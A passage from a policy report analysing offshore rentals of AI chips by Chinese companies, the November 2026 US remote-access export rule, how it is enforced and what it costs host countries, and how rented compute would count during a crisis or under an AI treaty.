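Later that month, some sellers of Nvidia chips went further and told neoclouds they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This followed the new US rule, which Morrison Foerster says requires licenses for chips in data centers that provide significant compute to Chinese companies. This pressure could reduce rentals to Chinese companies, but it also gives neoclouds a reason to conceal the ones they keep. Customer records from before November may therefore be more accurate than later ones.

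### Would a government's estimate be better?

The US government could probably estimate the capacity of chips that American companies own much better than the public estimates do. Oracle knows the size of its cluster for ByteDance, which is the largest uncertainty in the public figures. The cluster accounts for 45 percent of the capacity in the named deals if it has 120,000 H100-equivalents and 81 percent if it has 625,000, so getting the figure from Oracle would improve the estimate more than years of studying satellite images.

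American providers could also use billing records to report their smaller Chinese customers. Officials would still have to identify subsidiaries and resellers, but they would no longer have to guess how many of those providers' deals journalists had missed.

The advantage is smaller for foreign neoclouds. The named deals with them total only about 148,000 H100-equivalents, most of it planned, but undiscovered rentals are probably with such companies too. Export licenses and intelligence could help Washington find some of these rentals. But Tan notes that US government auditors found BIS already stretched by enforcing the rules on physical chips.

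The known details of the August review suggest that BIS did not have a good total then. Its enforcement team started by listing countries, which it would have had little reason to do if it already knew how much Chinese companies rented in each. Other agencies may have known more. Kratsios's accusation implies that someone in the government had information about Moonshot, but the White House had not coordinated his statement with the Commerce Department. Officials can know a lot about one company without having a reliable national estimate, or without sharing what they know with the agency that needs it.

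China's government may be in the best position to know how much computing Chinese companies rent, because it can ask ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent directly what they rent from every provider.

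## What does the US rule of November 2026 restrict, and what will it reveal?

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a US license to provide advanced chips to any foreign data center that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The smallest of the named deals is about eight times that size. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Their applications could give the US government its first systematic record of what Chinese companies rent abroad. But companies that expect a refusal have little reason to apply, and some of the demand may move to places the rule does not cover.

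### Two earlier attempts

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit offshore rentals as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also created controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. Many countries would have had a cap on chip imports, measured in total processing performance (TPP). Under the bureau's *Advanced Compute Resources* guidance, a company that passed a special review could get its own allowance in a country, and its chips would no longer count against that country's cap.

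The Diffusion Rule dealt with renting mainly through promises from buyers. For certain shipments, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips to countries outside an approved list, and the promise also covered cloud rentals, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. For shipments of more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first chips shipped.

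After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one, and in the meantime data centers in Malaysia could keep importing chips for Chinese tenants. The November rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

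On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled hardware over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The Senate version has sponsors from both parties (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but the Senate had not passed the bill by August 2026, and the administration went ahead without it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied instead on a 2018 export control law.

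### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two license requirements, one based on who will use the chips and the other on which country they are going to.

The requirement based on use applies worldwide. An exporter needs a license to send chips to a data center if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. Exporters and data centers must also investigate who owns and controls their customers.

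The license requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. If a data center in Johor buys chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to ByteDance, the data center needs a license once the rental passes the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier also cannot avoid the requirement by installing the chips in a foreign-made server.

The rule counts several data centers as one if their operator connects them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Otherwise, a cloud company could divide one Chinese customer's chips among neighboring buildings and keep each below the limit.

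Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions."

The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers them less of a security threat. ByteDance can therefore keep renting chips abroad to choose what TikTok users see, but its provider needs a license if the same chips train or run a large language model.

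The second requirement covers any shipment of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter or other party transferring the chips files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption does not extend to the worldwide requirement, so Oracle can import chips into Malaysia for an American customer without a license but needs one to import chips above the limit for ByteDance.

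BIS says it will review applications for data centers with Chinese customers case by case. Renting could remain easier than buying, because BIS still refuses by default when a Chinese company wants chips for its own data center in Malaysia. How much the rule reduces rentals will depend heavily on how many licenses BIS grants.

### How low is the limit?

Dividing the limit by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips a Chinese customer can rent at one site without a license:

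12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = about 300 B200s

B200s often come in racks of 72, so a data center could rent out four racks but not five. Four racks need about 600 kilowatts, a tiny fraction of what a large AI data center uses.

All of the named deals with a known size are well above the limit:

| Deal | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the limit | Requirements that apply to new chips |
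|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Oracle, Malaysia | 120,000–625,000 | 160–820 | Use |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia | 90,000 | 120 | Use and destination |
| Tencent and Datasection, Japan and Australia | Up to 37,500 | Up to 50 | Use |
| Tencent and Nscale, Indonesia | 15,000 | 20 | Use and destination |
| INF Tech and Indosat, Indonesia | 5,800 | 8 | Use and destination |

A developer could still do useful work below the limit. With the chips at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a year of training would provide:

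760 × 989 trillion × 0.40 = about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

3 × 10¹⁷ × 31.5 million seconds = about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just under a tenth of the 2023 reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training DeepSeek's V3 would take about five months on 760 chips. So the limit would not have prevented V3, but it is far too low for a model like Kimi K3, which Moonshot reportedly trained on about 20,000 chips.

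A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of many unrelated data centers. Ten such contracts would provide about 7,600 H100-equivalents, enough for a lot of inference and experiments. Replacing the million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate would take more than 1,300 contracts, so splitting rentals this way is unlikely to preserve most of China's offshore capacity.

It is less clear how the limit applies to a data center with many small Chinese customers. Ten companies renting 100 H100s each would exceed it together but not individually. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies", while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity". Morrison Foerster suggests that companies submit comments to BIS on the limit and how it adds up capacity. If each customer counts separately, neoclouds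 could keep a sizable Chinese business without a license.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year under an exception for small orders, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new limit. But the exception applied to what a buyer imported each year, whereas the new limit applies to what a data center provides to Chinese users, however long ago it bought the chips.

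### What records will the rule create?

The license applications should come closer to a use count than any existing source, because the requirement depends on who uses the chips. The rule's other records will mostly describe buyers:

| Record | What it should show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Application to serve Chinese customers | The provider, the site, the customer and the amount of compute | Rentals below the limit, recommendation systems, providers that do not apply |
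| Application to ship chips to one of the five countries | The buyer and the planned use | Later changes in who rents the chips |
| Reports on American companies' chips in the five countries | The owner and the country | The companies that rent the chips |

If Oracle wants to continue serving ByteDance in Johor after February 17, it will have to apply to BIS, which would then have good reason to ask how large the cluster is. The answer could remove the largest uncertainty in the public estimates, which is whether the cluster has 120,000 H100-equivalents, 625,000 or some other number. An application from Datasection could similarly establish whether Tencent is the customer behind NauNau Japan.

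The applications could also show how many deals journalists have missed, a number for which ChinaTalk had to guess at a multiplier. Almost any cluster large enough to affect the national total would be above the limit, so if every provider applied, BIS could add up the capacity they reported. It would have to remove duplicates, for example when one provider rents chips from another and both name the same Chinese customer.

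However, some providers will end their Chinese contracts instead of applying, and others may hide them. An honest application could draw attention to past conduct, so a provider may hesitate to give BIS a detailed history of its Chinese business, even though Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". Large companies such as Oracle have more reason to apply, because they need a steady supply of new chips and would find a big cluster hard to conceal.

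The exemption for recommendation systems leaves another gap. Leaving these systems out of an estimate of China's capacity to train leading models is reasonable, but a provider has to rely partly on what ByteDance says it is running. A company could also rent a cluster for recommendations and later use it for another purpose. That change would require a license, but BIS might never learn of it.

Outside researchers may learn very little. The Commerce Department generally keeps license applications confidential, so the applications could mainly widen the gap between what the US government knows and what the public knows. Researchers may still get indirect evidence from listed companies that have to tell investors about a refused license or a lost customer.

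Host governments may not have this information either. On December 1, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials lacked complete records of who buys Nvidia's chips for the country's data centers and could not enforce the US rules without them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He wants the US government to provide a list of importers so that Malaysia can track shipments in a public registry. The registry would help researchers identify chip owners but would not show who rents from them.

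Figures from before and after the deadline will be hard to compare. Suppose the known rentals fall from 700,000 H100-equivalents to 300,000 by the middle of 2027. The other 400,000 could be idle, in use by new customers from other countries, or still in use by Chinese companies under less visible contracts. Only the first two cases would reduce the compute that China uses.

### Where could the demand go?

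For Chinese companies, the most obvious alternative is to use American data centers. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, and BIS describes its target as overseas data centers, so it appears to leave these companies free to rent chips that an American provider bought and installed in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would close at least part of this gap. It aims to bring some foreign use of chips located in the United States under export controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

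There would be enough capacity for the work displaced by the rule. King estimated that cloud companies worldwide had about 9 million H100-equivalents available to rent at the end of 2025, many of them held by American companies. Moving a cluster's work from Johor to Virginia would not change China's total in a use count. But US agencies could get the provider's records more easily, which may deter Chinese companies. American providers may also refuse the work, since accepting it could draw criticism in Congress.

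Moving to Japan or Europe would not avoid the worldwide requirement, but it could make a violation harder to detect, because exporters do not need a license for every shipment there, as they now do for Malaysia. BIS would depend on suppliers to notice that a Japanese company was buying chips for a Chinese customer, which an intermediary like NauNau could make difficult.

Smuggling could increase because Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips will be willing to pay more for smuggled ones. The licenses for the five countries should make it harder to buy large numbers of chips there under false pretenses. But many chips are already there, and some operators are reportedly trying to sell theirs. A legal sale within Malaysia now needs a US license unless the buyer is exempt, so an owner with expensive idle chips may be tempted to sell them illegally. If those chips went to China, a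 researcher would have to move them from the estimate of rented compute to that of smuggled compute, and the total would stay the same.

Chinese companies could also install Chinese-made chips abroad. If they used Huawei's chips, they would not need to find a US-licensed provider, but installing chips in Malaysia would leave fewer for use in China. Foreign rentals would then add to China's total compute only if Huawei made more chips. The rule also makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made in factories elsewhere, which limits another possible source of supply.

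None of these options seems able to fully replace the largest clusters, at least in the short term. A new site with hundreds of megawatts takes a long time to build, and smuggled chips usually arrive in smaller lots. Inference is easier to move because it does not need one large cluster. The rule may therefore reduce Chinese companies' capacity to train leading models abroad more than it reduces the total compute they use there.

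### Does BIS have the authority?

The main legal doubt comes from BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014, which put cloud computing outside its export regulations. BIS had also long held that a company did not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they could not download it. The House passed its bill partly because many people saw a gap in BIS's authority to regulate rentals.

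BIS can reply that the rule regulates chips, not cloud services. Export controls have long depended on how a buyer will use a product as well as where it is going, and BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls." On this view, refusing to let Aolani import 36,000 chips for ByteDance is an ordinary export decision. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier view of cloud computing without completely overturning it.

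This defense is strong for new shipments, because they are clearly exports. It also has some basis when a data center assigns existing chips to a new Chinese customer, since US regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's use or user. It is weakest when a data center continues a contract from before the rule. If ByteDance keeps renting Oracle's chips in Johor, for example, the chips do not move or change user. That may be why these providers risk restrictions on future exports under the rule, which does not treat the rental itself as an illegal export.

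A provider that depends on Nvidia may comply even if it doubts the rule would survive a court challenge, because losing its supply of new chips could ruin it before the court decided. Penalties for rentals from before November would be harder to defend, since companies could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

BIS also took the unusual step of putting the rule into effect before inviting comments, which it will accept until January 19, 2027. Existing providers need their licenses four weeks later, so BIS has little time to change the limit in response. Any opposition seems more likely to come from companies than from the House, where John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step," according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

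### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS was already struggling to enforce its rules on physical chips. It now has to review licenses for five more countries and look for Chinese customers in data centers around the world. Malaysia alone has approved 117 data center projects with a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). A Chinese customer could reach the limit by renting B200s that draw 0.6 megawatts, which is too small a rental for an inspector to find by looking at buildings.

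The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also did not write the rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," according to Stan. The bureau's staff may still administer the rule well, but they will have to answer technical questions about a rule that other agencies wrote.

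The argument that the rule can be enforced rests on the small number of suppliers. Nvidia and a few server makers can cut off a data center anywhere, and they risk penalties if they sell to one that they have reason to think serves Chinese customers above the limit. Some sellers refused to supply such neoclouds within weeks of the announcement, before BIS had punished anyone under the rule. A seller may even refuse a legal sale because checking the customer's tenants costs more than the sale is worth. This pressure works best on companies that plan to expand, since losing suppliers matters less to a provider that already has all the chips it needs.

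BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. The response to the Megaspeed scandal suggests that a host government will act when it knows which companies to target. On November 24, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist. Malaysia then told data center operators not to host or lease space to any of them. Officials who lack even a list of chip importers will find it much harder to identify a Chinese customer behind an intermediary.

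### What does the rule cost the host countries?

Malaysia has the most at stake among the five countries. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion). A former manager of a Malaysian data center project, based in Shanghai, told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen." The former manager said operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it intended for Chinese customers. This is one person's guess, but it fits the reports that lenders are pausing loans for projects with Chinese tenants.

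The damage could be smaller because American companies can still import chips into Malaysia without the new destination license. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor over the same nine months, investing about RM60 billion across all industries, compared with China's RM38 billion. Data centers that run social media and online shopping may also keep much of their Chinese business. An American developer could take over a site that a Chinese customer leaves, although smaller neoclouds without American tenants have fewer options.

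Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated. Johari said on November 18 that data centers should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to explain the licenses and the rules for providing services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The third-party rules matter most for rentals because a data center may have no direct contract with the company that uses its chips. Others in Malaysia wanted clearer guidance and more support for companies, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

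Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has set limits on that cooperation. On December 1, he said Malaysia would accept US conditions on chips that American companies make there but would not stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His remarks concerned factories more than cloud rentals, but they suggest that Malaysia will enforce specific US rules without agreeing to exclude Chinese companies in general.

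By December 6, Anwar was calling the restrictions "quite worrying." He said they could affect tens of thousands of workers, but that the situation was under control for now. He had discussed them with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and said the two governments had begun negotiating a joint response, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He also wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to take a common position. Singapore has reason to work with Washington, since Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed. A joint position could win the region clearer rules or faster licenses, but the countries are competing for the same American investment.

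### Could China retaliate?

After the United States tightened chip controls in December 2024, China quickly restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). China could use similar measures again, and the harm to American industry might exceed the benefit of slowing a few Chinese developers.

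Beijing has been pressing its technology companies to use domestic chips, and the rule adds to that pressure. If Beijing wants Huawei to replace Nvidia, it has less reason to fight for access to Nvidia chips in Johor. It could still retaliate to discourage further controls, even if it doesn't object to this one.

Beijing could also limit what the rule reveals by forbidding Chinese companies to tell foreign cloud providers who owns them or what they run. Providers would then have to drop those customers or apply for licenses with incomplete information. BIS might reduce the rentals by refusing such applications, but it would learn less about the customers.

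## How should offshore capacity be counted when relations turn hostile?

In a serious crisis, Chinese companies could quickly lose access to many of the chips they rent abroad, but they would keep every model they had already trained on them. An estimate of what China could train during a conflict should therefore count only the offshore capacity likely to remain available after a cutoff, while an estimate of what it has already trained should include all the offshore computing that went into its models.

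### What would a cutoff take away?

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 100,000 H100s in Malaysia and trains a model on them for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the run reaches 40 percent of that:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

4 × 10¹⁹ × 7.8 million seconds = about 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 100 times the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts at 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the provider disconnected the developer on day 91, the finished weights could already be in China, since copying them takes hours. A developer with a cluster this size could have started the run when the November rule took effect and finished it by the time its provider needed a license.

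A cutoff on day 60 would do more damage, but the developer could continue from its last saved copy. With 20,000 H100s in China, it would need 150 days instead of 30 to complete the remaining third of the run. Finishing the run on Huawei's chips could take even longer, because engineers would have to adapt the software.

However, the developer would need a recent copy at home. When Microsoft suspended services to the Indian oil company Nayara Energy in 2025, Nayara's new email provider could not retrieve old messages stored in Microsoft's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. A Chinese developer that kept its only saved copies in Malaysia could lose months of training the same way.

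A trained model remains usable after a cutoff, but its advantage shrinks. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After a year, another developer might use 10²⁶ operations to match the model trained with 3 × 10²⁶. An estimate of what a rival has trained should therefore include training dates.

Whether to count rented chips depends on the question:

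| Question about China | How to count rented chips abroad |
|---|---|
| What could its developers train now? | Count the chips that are running |
| What could they train during a conflict? | Count only the chips they would probably still be able to use |
| How many people could they serve during a conflict? | Count only the chips they would probably still be able to use |
| What have they already trained? | Count all past training, including on chips they have since lost |

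If Chinese companies kept, for example, a tenth of the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts abroad, they would have 1.9 million during a conflict, a third less than the peacetime total of 2.8 million. A flat discount can mislead, because a large cluster would probably either keep running or shut down completely. Separate totals with and without the Oracle cluster in Johor would be more useful than an average.

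### Who could cut off access?

Several parties could stop a Chinese company from using rented chips:

| Who acts | How | How quickly | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Closes the customer's account | Hours or days | Lost revenue and lawsuits |
| Chip maker | Withholds new chips, parts and support | Months or years | Installed chips keep working |
| Host government | Orders the provider or data center to stop | Days, if it knows which site to target | Lost investment and anger in Beijing |
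| United States | Imposes sanctions or refuses licenses | Days for sanctions; 90 days under the November rule | Chinese retaliation |

Nvidia can do much more to prevent a provider from expanding than to stop a cluster that is already running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips without spare parts would lose about 450 in a year. Chips that spend all their time on training may fail more often, but a shortage of spares would hardly matter in a crisis lasting a few months.

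The US government has more power over Oracle than over Aolani. Oracle is an American company and would have to obey a US order immediately. Washington could threaten to stop Aolani, a Singaporean company, from getting new chips, but the threat would be much weaker if Aolani already expected to get none. Oracle's cluster is probably also the largest that any Chinese company rents, so much of China's offshore capacity may be with the provider Washington could most easily order to stop.

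### What do earlier cutoffs show?

*When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) describes several cases in which sanctions led companies to suspend digital services. In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara, which is 49 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days, although there is no public evidence that the EU ordered it to. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services shortly before a hearing.

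Adobe announced in October 2019 that it would shut off its software throughout Venezuela to comply with a US order, then got a license and restored service within weeks. Adobe stopped first and worked out what the law allowed afterward. A cloud company that feared US penalties might likewise cut off a Chinese customer before the US government had named that customer in any restriction.

Sanctions have also taken effect in countries whose governments had not imposed them. In 2018 SWIFT, the Belgian company that runs the main messaging system for international payments, suspended some Iranian banks under pressure from US sanctions, and the EU publicly regretted the decision. In 2022 US and British sanctions on a Russian bank led other banks to block the accounts of its Dutch subsidiary, and many of the subsidiary's technology suppliers said they could no longer support it. The subsidiary went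 bankrupt although it was still solvent. These cases suggest that Malaysia's objections might not stop an American provider from disconnecting ByteDance.

The comparison has limits, because none of these customers was as important to its supplier as ByteDance is to Aolani. Christakis also stresses that such cutoffs have been rare and narrow. A reversal like Microsoft's would matter for training too, because a developer that lost access for two weeks could resume from its last saved copy and finish two weeks late.

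Cutting off China's largest technology companies would also risk stronger retaliation. Tan notes that when the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, though it was also responding to US tariffs. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, and the US defense industry depends on these magnets.

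Tan argues that restricting cloud access could slow Chinese AI quickly, but that Washington can use this leverage only once. A cutoff would give Chinese companies reason to shift from foreign providers to domestic chips. The November rule already uses some of this leverage. BIS can still approve licenses now and refuse them in a crisis, but Chinese companies know this and have reason to do their most important training while they have access.

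### Which hosts would cooperate?

Japan, a US ally with relatively little Chinese business at stake, seems the most likely to cooperate. Singapore would probably act against a company that clearly broke US law. Its government said in a statement on November 16 that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). That statement might not apply to a company whose rental was legal.

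Malaysia is harder to predict, because its government supports compliance with the November rule but refuses to turn away Chinese investors. AsiaOne reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, much of which would be at risk if it alienated either the United States or China. Malaysia might let American providers disconnect Chinese customers without ordering other providers to do the same. Indonesia, where Indosat says it treats American and Chinese customers alike, could also take this approach.

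These positions concern a peacetime export rule, and a military crisis could change them. Host governments also need to know where the chips are, and Malaysia's records are incomplete. In the first days of a crisis, the providers' decisions would probably matter more than those of the host governments.

Lenders can also react quickly, but they mainly affect future capacity. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), four of the stalled data center loans totaled $7.8 billion, but none had collapsed by late November. A forecast for a long conflict should discount unfinished projects more heavily than running ones.

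### What happens if planners count too little or too much?

Planners who leave out offshore capacity may be surprised by how soon a rival can finish a training run. Suppose American planners believe a Chinese developer's largest cluster is the 20,000 H100s it has at home. They would expect a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations to take 450 days. If the developer also rents 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, it could finish the run there in 90 days, almost a year earlier than the planners expect.

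The International Atomic Energy Agency once made a similar mistake. Its reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country. The equivalent here would be to look at all the compute China's companies use instead of only the data centers in China.

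Assuming the worst about every unidentified cluster causes other problems. Assigning all 584,000 H100-equivalents at DayOne's Nusajaya campus to China, for example, could raise ChinaTalk's total by as much as a fifth. If the United States built more data centers in response, China might see the construction as a threat and expand too. Chinese planners could make the same mistake about American-owned clusters in Southeast Asia.

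There is some evidence for this reaction. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that lawmakers in the United States and China appear to be retreating from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. An inflated estimate of the other side's compute would strengthen that fear. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and warn that this could undermine an agreement between the two.

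Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate offshore capacity depends on the decision. A high estimate is a sensible basis for protecting power grids against AI-assisted cyberattacks, since better security is useful even if the estimate is wrong, but it doesn't justify abandoning safety tests in order to move faster. Overestimating rented capacity could also lead Washington to expect too much from cutting off China's access, and to risk Chinese retaliation for a small gain.

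### Would a limit on AI training cover rented chips?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know that the other was not breaking the limit in a third country, such as Malaysia. Among recent proposals, Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty, while Baker and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examine ways to check compliance with one. Avellar and Grunewald focus on export controls but suggest that their methods could later support a treaty.

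| Proposal | Chips in third countries | Would host states have to join? |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The same limits and inspections apply as in the United States and China | Yes; countries outside the agreement may not own or run AI chips that could be used to develop superintelligence without supervision |
| Baker and colleagues | Verifiers must rule out hidden data centers and undeclared use by anyone | Probably, for equipment on site; intelligence agencies could work without them |
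| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Verifiers track chips through the supply chain | Those with significant compute would |
| Avellar and Grunewald | US export rules follow the chips abroad | No, but some checks need their cooperation |

The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. The Malaysian cluster in the worked example would pass that limit in about seven hours. Even the roughly 760 H100s that the November rule allows without a license would pass it in 38 days. A treaty with such a low limit would have to cover rentals that the United States does not currently restrict.

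Countries in the agreement would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and open it to inspection. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, but the draft does not require it to name the tenants. Tenants' names matter less here than in a national estimate because the limit applies whoever rents the chips. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so inspectors from both countries would have to go to Johor if ByteDance wanted to do such a run there.

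The draft makes each country responsible for training by any "entity within its jurisdiction." Both Malaysia, where the chips are, and China, where ByteDance is headquartered, could be responsible for ByteDance's run. The overlap would make it harder to escape the rules by moving abroad, but each government could still blame the other for a violation.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to use their influence, and sanctions if necessary, to bring nearly every other country into the agreement. Host countries could keep their existing data centers and use them to run permitted models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and host countries might object to rules over which only the United States and China would initially hold vetoes.

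A treaty would not undo past training either. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. The draft would let people keep using these models but forbid training any of them further with more than 10²³ operations. A Chinese company that had trained a model in Malaysia before the treaty could therefore keep running it.

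Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Whistleblower programs could start soonest, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. The technical methods need more research before they could withstand a government determined to cheat.

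*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that concentrating compute in fewer countries would reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Offshore renting increases that number, since the government of each new host country also has to cooperate. Small sites may matter too, because a developer trying to hide a large run could divide it among clusters of about 5,000 chips, though less efficiently.

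One option that would suit neutral hosts is to limit how much data can enter or leave a small group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but not to the tenant's code. Malaysia could then keep Chinese customers who only wanted to run finished models.

### Do location checks identify the user?

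A location check shows only where a chip is. In the method that Avellar and Grunewald describe, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another chip cannot easily reply in its place. A chip that replies within a millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away, given the speed of signals in optical fiber.

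A server in Singapore could use this measurement to confirm that a chip was not in Beijing. But the 100-kilometer circle includes both Singapore and much of Johor, so the measurement alone would not show which country the chip was in. It also would not show whether the chip was running ByteDance's model or OpenAI's.

Researchers have built a basic system for checking the location of H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. A network of servers for these checks would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method cannot track chips in transit or in storage, and a smuggler might use fast private connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The checks could help reveal smuggling, but they would not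 show who rents a chip.

Identifying the user takes a different check. Avellar and Grunewald recommend investigating buyers more strictly before export, including searching corporate records for hidden owners. But a buyer can pass that investigation and rent the chips to someone else a year later. The most relevant method for rentals is an audit of how much capacity a cloud provider supplies to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and note that nobody currently uses them to enforce export controls.
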